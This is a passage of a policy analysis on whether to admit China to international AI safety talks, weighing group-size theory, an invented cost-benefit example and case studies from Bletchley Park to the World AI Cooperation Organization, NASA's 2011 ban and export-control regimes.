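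The conjectures support different group sizes for AI talks between the United States and China. A small group is favoured because enforcement would be hard and each side doubts the other's aims, but a large one is favoured because the two countries disagree over who will lead in AI. A small group could still include China. If the aim is a limit that binds both countries, the smallest forum that can agree on it is the two of them, so the difficulty of enforcement supports bilateral talks rather than a club of American allies. A large group would also do little to settle the dispute over leadership, because the United States and China would still be the two leading countries if Kenya or Singapore joined.

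AI talks also depart from the theory's assumptions. A government that thinks a few months' lead could decide the contest will care less about gains from cooperation ten years from now. The conjectures cover what members learn about one another's intentions, but not the technical secrets they might learn at meetings, so an organiser has to assess that danger separately.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) makes a different argument for exclusion. Many international organisations start with far fewer members than their founders eventually hope for, and the paper argues that founders have a rational reason to do this. Organisations that start small and admit others later tend to reach deeper commitments, meaning that members change their behaviour more.

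Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning with an example of eleven states that pollute the same water, numbered from most to least keen to cut pollution. Members vote on a single limit for everyone, and under simple majority voting the result is the limit that the middle member prefers. That member is state 6 if all eleven join, but state 3 if only the five keenest do, so the smaller group adopts a stricter limit. The founders can admit each of the others once it is willing to accept a strict limit.

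Gilligan objects that this result depends on every member having the same limit. Many treaties set different limits for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol did for greenhouse gas emissions. A reluctant state can then join on weaker terms without weakening anyone else's, so excluding it only loses its contribution. He adds that a state outvoted on a treaty can refuse to sign it.

Some evidence does support the trade-off. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of the WTO and the trade agreement that preceded it, found that both changed their members' behaviour most when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more countries joined and eventually became statistically insignificant. This fits the argument for starting small, although the pattern alone doesn't prove that the newcomers caused the decline.

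For AI, whether to exclude a state depends largely on whether the forum is writing one rule for everyone. A reluctant member could weaken a common standard for testing models before release for all, so a few willing states might write the first version. Duties to report incidents can differ from country to country, so excluding China from talks about them would not make anyone else's duties stricter.

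Starting small also has a drawback that is missing from the pollution example. The excluded states in that example only go on polluting as before, whereas China has founded a rival organisation. Waiting is also riskier with AI than with pollution. If a developer outside the group releases the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime, admitting its government the following year will not undo the release.

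### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A group of allied states runs a forum to agree on incident definitions and testing procedures and to share tests for dangerous capabilities. The group is considering whether to admit a rival. Officials rate the benefit of covering the rival's AI systems at 30 points and the harm from a leak at 120.

Admitting the rival is worthwhile if the benefit is greater than the increase in the probability of a leak multiplied by the harm from a leak. With a benefit of 30 points and a harm of 120, the break-even increase is 30 ÷ 120, or 25 percentage points. The officials think that admission would raise the probability by 40 percentage points. The expected loss would then be 48 points, 18 more than the benefit, so they should refuse.

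Suppose the forum is split, with definitions and procedures in one part and tests in the other. Most of the benefit comes from the first part, while almost all the harm from a leak would come from the second.

**Admitting a rival to a whole forum and to its parts (invented numbers)**

| What the rival may attend | Benefit | Cost of a leak | Expected loss at 40% | Net result | Break-even probability |
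|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole forum | 30 | 120 | 48 | −18 | 25% |
| Open part: definitions and procedures | 24 | 10 | 4 | +20 | None: admission pays even if a leak is certain |
| Closed part: tests for dangerous capabilities | 6 | 110 | 44 | −38 | About 5% |

The officials should admit the rival to the open part but not the closed part. This gains 20 points, while refusing it entirely gains nothing and admitting it to everything loses 18. Doing this doesn't require them to trust the rival any more than before.

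A split forum can still leak, because some people will attend both parts and talk. If this adds a 10% chance of giving away the closed material, the expected loss rises by 11 points and the gain falls to 9. Once that added chance passes about 18%, admitting the state to the open part does more harm than good. It may then make sense to send different people to the two parts.

The probability in this calculation should be only the increase caused by attendance. Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of obtaining the tests if it attends, but hacking and disloyal staff already give it a 50% chance if it doesn't. Attendance then adds only 10 percentage points. The expected loss for the undivided forum is 12, well below the benefit of 30, so even that forum should admit the rival. Officials who attribute the entire risk of theft to attendance will exclude the rival too often.

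Doubts about whether the rival will keep its word reduce the benefit of admitting it to the open part, rather than increase the expected loss. If there is a 50% chance that it will apply what it agrees to, the benefit falls from 24 to 12, which is still three times the expected loss.

In practice, officials could not put reliable numbers on any of this, and they would disagree about the units. Companies would bear much of the harm from a leak, while the public would benefit from fewer accidents. The calculation is most useful for finding out what officials disagree about. Two officials who reach opposite conclusions may agree on how honest the rival is and disagree only about how much of the leaked information it already has.

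### Three grounds for exclusion

People who want to exclude China from a forum may want to protect information, punish conduct or work only with like-minded states. They often call all three aims "security", but each justifies excluding a state from a different kind of forum.

Protecting information is a good reason to exclude a state from meetings that handle secrets, such as the content of biological tests, the scores of unreleased models or the defences around model files. It is a poor reason to exclude a state from a summit that produces a public declaration, and no reason to exclude a rival from an incident channel, which exists to pass information to the other side. Organisers who rely on this ground should be able to name the information they are protecting, and should apply the same rule to a friendly state that cannot keep secrets.

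Excluding a state as punishment is justified when it has abused the forum itself. A government that published another member's confidential incident report could fairly lose access to such reports for a year, with stated terms for its return. Exclusion is a weak penalty for conduct elsewhere. The excluded state loses little if the forum gives its members little, and if the forum is valuable, as a working incident channel would be, the states that impose the penalty also lose the warnings they would have received from the excluded state. Measures aimed at the firms or people responsible do not cut off those warnings.

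Groups that make policy together can legitimately limit membership to like-minded states. NATO, for example, expects new members to meet certain domestic political requirements. Governments can hardly coordinate export controls against China with Chinese officials present, and the G7 may reasonably want to discuss AI among democracies. Small groups of similar states also reach agreement faster. But two governments do not need similar political systems to share an interest in stopping a program that spreads across the internet by itself. Like-mindedness is therefore a bad test for membership in forums on accidents. It is also a bad test for any forum that claims to write rules for the whole world.

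Organisers should give their real reason for excluding a state. If they tell a government that the obstacle is how it handles secrets, it can improve and apply again. But if they actually object to one-party rule, the improvement will make no difference, and the government will conclude that the conditions were never sincere.

### The case for and against admitting China

One argument for excluding a state is that it can't be trusted to keep its agreements. Before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the former British prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor Rishi Sunak that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to agreements made at such a meeting. A South China Morning Post article that quotes her letter concedes that she may be right, but argues that Britain was right to invite China because Britain was trying to build consensus on AI risks. It adds that only the United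 States invests more in AI than China does.

Truss's objection is strong when a forum depends on promises nobody can check, but much weaker when members compare evidence or definitions, because the other members can use what they learn even if China breaks its promises.

Air Street Press, an investor's publication, bases its opposition on China's record in international bodies. It argues that China still violates the market-opening commitments it made when it joined the WTO in 2001. It also accuses China of trying to move decisions about internet standards to a United Nations agency in which only states can negotiate. The second charge is more relevant to AI, since a member could steer a standards forum in the same way. Bucknall and colleagues call such conduct the exception. Organisers who fear it can limit what the forum decides, or require any standard to have support from several groups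 of members.

RAND argues that talking to China would benefit the United States. Experts who know one another can cooperate quickly when the need arises, and it may be too late to build those relationships after an accident. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped the two countries cooperate on locks for nuclear weapons. The lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND also thinks the United States can learn from China, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

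RAND shares the worry that safer AI would also be easier for an army to deploy. American officials similarly refused to give Pakistan the nuclear locks because they feared it would keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND therefore prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting to technical safety research. This argument concerns what to discuss with China and does not weaken the case for admitting China to some forums.

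Others expect less from admitting China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said after the September 2026 summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow. According to VOA, he thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. But he also said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. If he is right, organisers should expect only a modest benefit from admitting China, which could still justify admitting it to forums where a leak would do little harm.

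Chinese critics object to the way Washington uses the word "security". Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026) that American policy has moved from concern about ethical risks and harmful algorithms towards strategic competition and control of technology. She warns that security narratives could become "tools of exclusion". If governments use standards and controls mainly to raise barriers, she expects AI to split into rival blocs, with developing countries dependent on whoever controls the technology. She also thinks the same rivalry makes talks on military AI and infrastructure security more urgent.

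Much of this is a complaint about access to technology, and a government can answer it without changing who attends safety meetings. Admitting China to a forum on AI accidents does not oblige anyone to sell it chips. Xiao's warning is stronger when organisers cite security but cannot name anything sensitive that a delegate might learn. A Chinese scientist turned away from a meeting about published incident definitions, for example, could reasonably call this exclusion for its own sake.

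## What past invitations and exclusions achieved

Governments have invited China to some technical forums and kept it out of others. It is fairest to judge each decision by whether it achieved its stated purpose, because an exclusion meant to protect secrets can succeed without changing Chinese policy. It also matters whether anyone refused China a place, because China may never have tried to join some of the forums it is absent from.

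### Bletchley Park and the summits after it

Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told The Independent that the government could not keep the British public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the field. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reports that several experts saw a brief chance to bring China into the governance of AI. They expected other important venues, such as the G7, to exclude it, and thought its AI policy might be open to influence only for a while.

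Besides doubting that China would keep its word, Liz Truss wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that the concerns that led Britain to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network should have informed the guest list. Jonathan Berry, a technology minister, answered in City AM's *UK minister* that the summit would deal only with safety, and that Britain would not want to share advances in the technology itself "with anybody but our allies".

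Berry made the stronger argument. Huawei's equipment would have sat inside the British telephone network for years, whereas a summit delegate hears only what the other delegates choose to say. Truss's point about state control is a reason to watch what China proposes, but it doesn't show that Britain would lose anything by listening.

Britain admitted China to part of the summit and was evasive about the rest. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, took part on the first day, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, ministers from countries that Britain called "like-minded" held a smaller meeting. According to The Japan Times (2023), Britain did not list China among them, Wu was missing from the group photograph, and officials declined to say why. The next day his ministry said that he had been at the meeting.

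Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that China did not back that day's agreement on testing AI models, and that the Chinese ministry would not explain why. Diplomatic protocol may also have been a reason for the secrecy, since Wu was junior to the other participants. The secrecy lasted one day and made Britain look unsure of its decision.

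The invitation was a modest success, judged by the reason Cleverly gave for it. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) calls it a remarkable feat that China, the European Union and the United States signed one declaration when they agreed on very little else. The declaration is not binding, and it would be hard to show that it made anyone in Britain safer.

The invitation may have had more effect inside China. For *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They found that senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China, though a lower priority than economic growth, by attending the Bletchley summit and signing a global statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. A group of well-connected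 experts, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, then set up the China AI Safety and Development Association and launched it alongside the Paris AI summit.

Bletchley was only part of the cause. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s, and the summit gave them standing. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions. The association represents China abroad and does not appear set up to test models at home. The invitation therefore helped give foreigners Chinese counterparts to talk to, but as of mid-2025 it had not led to stricter safety rules for Chinese developers.

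At the next two summits, China did not join the governments' statement in Seoul but signed the final statement in Paris on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. A government that accepts an invitation may still decline to sign, depending on the text. So far, China has been more willing to sign broad principles than the Bletchley agreement on testing.

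### The network of AI safety institutes

Ten governments and government bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement describes the members as technical organisations and builds on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). China was not a member, but this was not clearly an exclusion, because the network was for institutes and China did not have one. Wasil and Durgin noted in 2024 that China had not announced plans for one.

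That explanation no longer applied three months later, when the Chinese association appeared. But UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten original members in December 2025, and the list was unchanged in 2026. It is unclear whether Beijing ever asked to join.

The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members later met in Seoul to continue work on best practice in evaluation, and the AI Security Institute has published the resulting document.

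The new name weakens the case for limiting membership to countries with similar politics, since measurement is a technical matter. But it strengthens the case for protecting information, since detailed comparisons of tests can reveal how to improve models. China can read the published document without joining, but it misses the discussion behind it, and the members don't hear what Chinese testers might have told them.

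Admitting the Chinese association poses real difficulties. Its relationship to the government is unclear, so members would not know whether it could commit China to anything. It also includes the China Center for Information Industry Development. That centre coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and provides what it describes as testing services to the military industry. A member that shared a sensitive test with the association would have to assume the centre might see it.

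Three institutions in the association already evaluate models: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear, which is a reason for specialists to compare methods. The network also cannot object to the association merely for being a coalition of existing bodies, since the Canadian and French institutes have the same structure.

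These points support inviting one of the three testing institutions to sessions on published methods, without making the whole association a member. The network could then learn whether the Chinese tests are any good before deciding whether to involve the institution further. So far the network has met its own purpose reasonably well, because its members have kept working together and produced common guidance. They might have done so with a Chinese observer at some meetings, but nobody has tried it.

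### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations, by contrast, invited everyone. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which has 40 members from all five UN regions. The panel's first report reviewed the evidence but made no recommendations. Tanner and colleagues explain that the chairs thought recommendations would politicise its work.

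Wide membership affected what governments wanted to discuss. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is a legitimate priority for countries with little computing power of their own. The panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A forum of 193 states will spend much of its time on how the rest can get access, and less on preventing accidents in the two countries with most of this computing power.

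Washington attends these meetings but resists giving them authority. In Geneva, a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption and economic growth. In June, at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, told the UN Security Council more bluntly on 23 September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

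MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios supported international discussion of new technologies but objected to a global regulator. That leaves the UN bodies room to collect evidence and compare practice, but little room to set rules that Washington would follow.

It is too early to say whether the open approach has worked. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has three years. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which officials and experts disagreed about Geneva. Several considered it a partial success, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the talk there abstract. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China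 first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents that involve open-weight models. If they are right, an open forum can extend an agreement between the two countries to others, but the two must reach it first.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Others followed, including Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan, which signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, 38 countries had signed.

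The organisation was still taking shape in late 2026. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November. Members also met in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls a first summit. At the meeting, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and its delegate complained about technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures".

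The organisation's formal remit is wide. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body for former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Membership carries no political conditions, and a Chinese official said of the original proposal that any willing government could join. The United States and its main allies have therefore chosen not to join.

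Specialists disagree about how much the organisation matters. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 sees it as part of an effort to build Beijing-led institutions. He thinks it can have an effect without replacing any existing forum, because training officials and setting standards gradually change what governments regard as normal. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová thinks it mostly brings together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and notes how little anyone knows about its funding.

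The two views are closer than they appear, since an organisation that hosts training courses could still spread Chinese standards over the years. Blablová also raises the possibility that the organisation could encourage stricter safety testing of Chinese models. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and these models are spreading quickly through developing countries, so stricter testing would benefit people well outside the organisation's membership. Western governments that dismiss the organisation as theatre would have no say in whether it encourages such testing.

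The US government has considered making countries choose between it and China on AI. Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, the draft warns that Pax Silica membership cannot be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries could not have it both ways. At the time, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble* quotes a Chinese trade scholar who calls the approach a "digital curtain", and notes that Reuters could not establish when or in what form the letter would be sent.

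Such a letter would make some sense for a supply chain, where a partner might pass on restricted chips, but much less for safety work. A country that belongs to both groups could bring one group's definition of an AI incident to the other, and the letter would push such countries to give up that role.

### Did exclusion help to cause it?

Xi put forward his Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for an international institution to govern AI, in October 2023, just before Bletchley and a year before the institutes' network existed. China proposed its new organisation eight months after the network began, but the earlier call suggests that the proposal was not simply a response to the West shutting China out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described the organisation as a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental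 AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The 2023 initiative called for an institution within the United Nations, but the one in Shanghai is independent. Exclusion is one possible reason for the change, and another is that China had more to offer by 2025. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead would attract little support without China's impressive and cheap open-weight models. It describes the organisation as a way to win over developing countries and set rules with their support. China would have had that motive even if every Western forum had included it.

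A place in the institutes' network would have given China some technical discussions with nine or ten other testing bodies, but no way to train officials in Africa or promote its models in Asia, so it was a poor substitute for what China built. American export controls are a more plausible influence than exclusion from the network. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese analysis that contrasts the organisation with a US-led approach of export controls and exclusive small groups.

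The evidence better supports the smaller claim that exclusion helped China to recruit. At the private discussion described by Tanner and colleagues, participants noted that Beijing presented itself as a partner helping countries to build their own capability, in contrast to an exclusive club, and that contrast depends on such a club existing. But participants also said that the organisation had few high-level signatories and no clear commitments, so the pitch had only limited success.

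The founders of the Chinese safety association, by contrast, modelled it on foreign institutes after being invited to Bletchley, and launched it at an international summit. It looks much more like an attempt to be included than a reaction to being left out, so organisers should not explain both bodies the same way.

### Space: the American law of 2011

The longest-running exclusion of China from technical cooperation with the United States is in space. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or with Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allowed it. Frank Wolf, the congressman who wrote the provision, was worried about espionage and China's human rights record. Congress has kept renewing the ban, but later versions let NASA cooperate if it first certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of passing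 on sensitive technology and will not involve officials responsible for human rights abuses.

China's space programme advanced anyway. It launched its first small space laboratory within months of the law and finished assembling a permanent space station in 2022. Chinese leaders had approved the plan for a station in 1992, almost twenty years before the law, so the exclusion was not the origin of the project, although some people conclude that it was. It may have strengthened the leaders' resolve.

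The law did put American scientists at a disadvantage. In December 2020 the Chinese probe Chang'e 5 brought back about 1.7 kilograms of rock and soil from the Moon, the first new lunar samples since a Soviet mission in 1976. Before researchers with NASA funding could apply to borrow some, NASA had to give Congress the required certification, which it did in late 2023. China did not announce loans to American universities until April 2025, when it named Brown and Stony Brook. Chinese laboratories had by then been studying the material for nearly four years.

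Officials also applied the law more widely than its text required. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets at one of its research centres in California, and several American and British astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf objected that his law restricted bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and its companies, and did not cover individuals at a multinational conference. NASA reversed the decision. Officials tend to apply such rules too strictly unless they are told clearly what is still allowed, because wrongly admitting a Chinese scientist is more likely to lead to an investigation than wrongly refusing one.

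It is much harder to tell whether the law achieved its main purpose, because any learning it prevented among Chinese engineers at NASA would have left no record. China's progress shows that the law did not hold it back for long, but the law was also meant to protect American work, and that could have been worthwhile anyway. The certification rule is the most useful part for AI, because it let officials permit harmless work without repealing the ban. Any similar restriction on AI research would need a faster version of the rule, since an incident warning cannot wait for weeks of review.

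### Missiles and nuclear exports

Two groups of exporting countries offer a closer comparison, because China's conduct directly affected their work. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime follow common rules on exporting missiles and their parts, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow common rules on exporting nuclear materials and equipment. Both groups decide by consensus. In 2004, the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China, but the Missile Technology Control Regime did not.

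By the time the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China, the country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promised in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities that were outside international inspection, and introduced export controls. The prospect of membership encouraged these changes, but so did the United States, which had made its own nuclear trade with China depend on better conduct. President Clinton did not certify that China had met the US conditions until 1998. China's admission is therefore evidence that conditions can work when several rewards encourage the same changes, but weaker evidence that an offer of membership can work alone.

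A few years after it was admitted, China agreed to supply two more reactors to Pakistan, although the group's rules bar such sales to countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. China argued that an agreement it had made before joining covered the reactors. The United States disputed this, but the group had no practical way to stop the sale. Membership also gave China a vote on other applicants, and in 2016 it was prominent among the members that opposed admitting India. Organisers should settle any exceptions for earlier agreements in writing before they admit a state, because afterwards they have less to offer and the new member can block decisions.

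The missile group turned China down. China had promised in the early 1990s to observe the group's guidelines, after the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, and had published its own list of controlled missile exports in 2002. Several members still doubted that it was enforcing these rules on Chinese companies. China has stayed outside the group, and the United States has continued to penalise Chinese firms for missile-related sales.

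This refusal served one purpose by keeping China, an exporter that members did not trust, out of meetings where they shared intelligence about buyers. It did less to change China's behaviour. China made most of its formal promises before 2004, while it still hoped to join, and the refusal left it without a clear way to apply again.

### Comparing the cases

**Invitations and exclusions, by ground and result**

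| Case | Decision about China | Ground | What followed | Did it meet its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, main sessions, 2023 | Invited | Risks cross borders and China is a leading developer | China signed the declaration, and Chinese experts later founded a safety association | Largely, for a meeting that bound nobody |
| Bletchley summit, ministers' session | Present but unacknowledged | Like-mindedness | China did not back the testing agreement | Partly |
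| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Absent, no known refusal | None stated, and China had no institute at first | Ten members produced common guidance | Yes, but China's absence may not have mattered |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2026 | Included with all states | Universal membership | One session and one report | Too early to say |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | China leads, and the United States stays out | Open to any willing state | 38 founding members, still being set up | Too early to say |
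| NASA restriction, 2011 | Excluded | Protecting information, and punishing human rights abuses | China advanced alone, and American scientists waited for lunar samples | Unknown for secrets, no visible effect on human rights |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004 | Admitted | Improved export conduct | New export controls before entry, disputed reactor sales after it | Partly |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 2004 | Refused | Doubts about export conduct | China kept its own rules, and disputed sales continued | Yes for protecting information, little for conduct |

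Eight decisions about one country cannot establish what exclusion generally does. China grew far richer over these decades, which by itself would explain much of its progress in space and AI. The record also probably makes exclusion for the sake of secrecy look less successful than it was, because results such as a signed declaration or a delayed loan of Moon rock are public, but there is no record of secrets that stayed safe because a delegate was not in the room.

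The two supplier groups make the best comparison because they judged the same country in the same year on similar conduct. China tightened its rules before both decisions, and its exports caused disputes after both. This suggests that the hope of admission influenced China more than admission or refusal did. But one pair of cases cannot rule out other explanations, especially since American sanctions and trade offers were also involved in both.

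Even a few cases can disprove a general claim. What happened after the NASA law shows that refusing to cooperate may not stop a capable state from catching up. And China founded its own AI organisation even though it had been invited to Bletchley and had a seat at the United Nations, so admitting it to a forum may not keep it from building a rival one.

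## Choosing the kind of meeting and what may be disclosed

Once organisers have decided which states to admit, they have to decide what kind of people to invite. Officials can commit their governments, but they have instructions on what to say, and few have tested a model. Scientists and company staff know the subject and can speak more freely, but no government has to act on what they agree.

### What each kind of meeting can deliver

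Official talks suit subjects on which both governments are ready to make commitments. Delegates report directly to their ministries, so the results reach the people who can act on them. But delegates may also have instructions to raise other disputes between the two countries.

Unofficial talks suit ideas that neither government has adopted, because participants can propose, for example, a limit on AI development without anyone mistaking it for national policy. Their ideas reach governments through published statements, private briefings and participants who advise ministers. What foreigners say in these talks may not stay private, because many Chinese experts work for state institutions and may have to report back.

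Mixed talks are useful for drafting because officials who attend in a personal capacity hear the technical arguments directly and can take a draft home without having agreed to it. The chair should make clear at the start who is speaking personally, or the other side may mistake a casual remark for policy.

Unofficial meetings can prepare the way for official ones. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that both sides kept discreet, partly to give their governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. Biden and Xi endorsed official talks in November 2023, though that doesn't prove the unofficial ones persuaded them.

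People who have negotiated with China tend to expect less of official talks. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial talks and AI safety work to rate the chance of progress on twelve subjects. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every subject. Kimmel found most of the respondents through professional contacts, so the poll is only a rough guide.

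### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) list four meetings, held in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. According to the participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao signed the first three statements, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate from the University of Toronto, signed those from Beijing and Venice. Wasil and Durgin also name HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as a signatory.

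The scientists have gone further than either government. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, they asked states to prepare for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that states could enforce common standards by denying market access to developers who ignore them.

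It is hard to trace any government decision to these meetings. Yao later helped found China's AI safety association, but so did people influenced by the Bletchley summit. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles the Venice proposal for emergency preparedness, but any government worried about accidents might have thought of it. The clearest effect is on other researchers, such as Bucknall and colleagues, who cite the Venice meeting as a reason to consider joint work on verification.

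Founders Pledge, a charity adviser that recommends funding the dialogues' umbrella organisation, complains in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that public arguments for unofficial talks are "often extremely fuzzy" about how the talks work. Organisers could make the effect of a meeting easier to trace by naming beforehand the official who will receive its conclusions, and asking that official six months later what happened to them.

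### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China meeting devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Its leaders were Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology.

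China sent people from six bodies, including its internet regulator, its industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. According to the Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, their leader was Yang Tao. He ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so two technology specialists faced a diplomat responsible for the whole relationship with Washington.

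The Americans wanted to compare approaches to AI safety and keep a line of communication open. They also complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance and protested against American technology restrictions. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China also joined such discussions to gain insight and influence, and to look like a responsible power.

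After the Geneva talks, the United States and China published separate accounts and announced no joint work. No second round followed under Biden, and neither government has explained why. An analyst writing for China-US Focus thinks such talks tend to stall over sanctions and that the two sides expect different results from them. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, warned just after the talks that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the state of US-China relations. The American election was also less than six months away when the two sides met.

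All of these explanations are plausible, but the meeting's design also made the talks easy to abandon. Participants left without tasks to finish or a date for the next round, so ending the talks interrupted no work. The two presidents still reached an understanding on nuclear weapons that November, which suggests that the two sides had some common ground and that the format was the larger obstacle.

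### Setting up a meeting

The host country should be acceptable to both sides and able to admit their engineers. A third country avoids the question of which side visits the other, and may issue visas faster. Unofficial talks can alternate between countries, as the IDAIS scientists' meetings have. Wherever they meet, delegates should bring empty laptops and phones, since any host's security service may try to access the devices.

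A mandate is a short written statement of the meeting's task. "Write a common glossary of testing terms by June" is a much better mandate than "Discuss AI safety", which is too broad, partly because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* similarly argues for discussing distinct risks as well as broad principles. The governments may also have different priorities. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Tsinghua researchers expected more from subjects such as fighting crime and terrorism than from defence.

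The mandate also determines which officials are in charge. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry places the first AI dialogue of 2026 within the two countries' trade consultations. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the broadcaster DW, reports that the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led his side in New York that September, and that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, took part. Their seniority gives the talks weight, but such negotiators may be tempted to trade safety work for tariff concessions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that separate meetings on chip exports could improve the atmosphere. Kimmel would likewise leave export controls to the economic talks.

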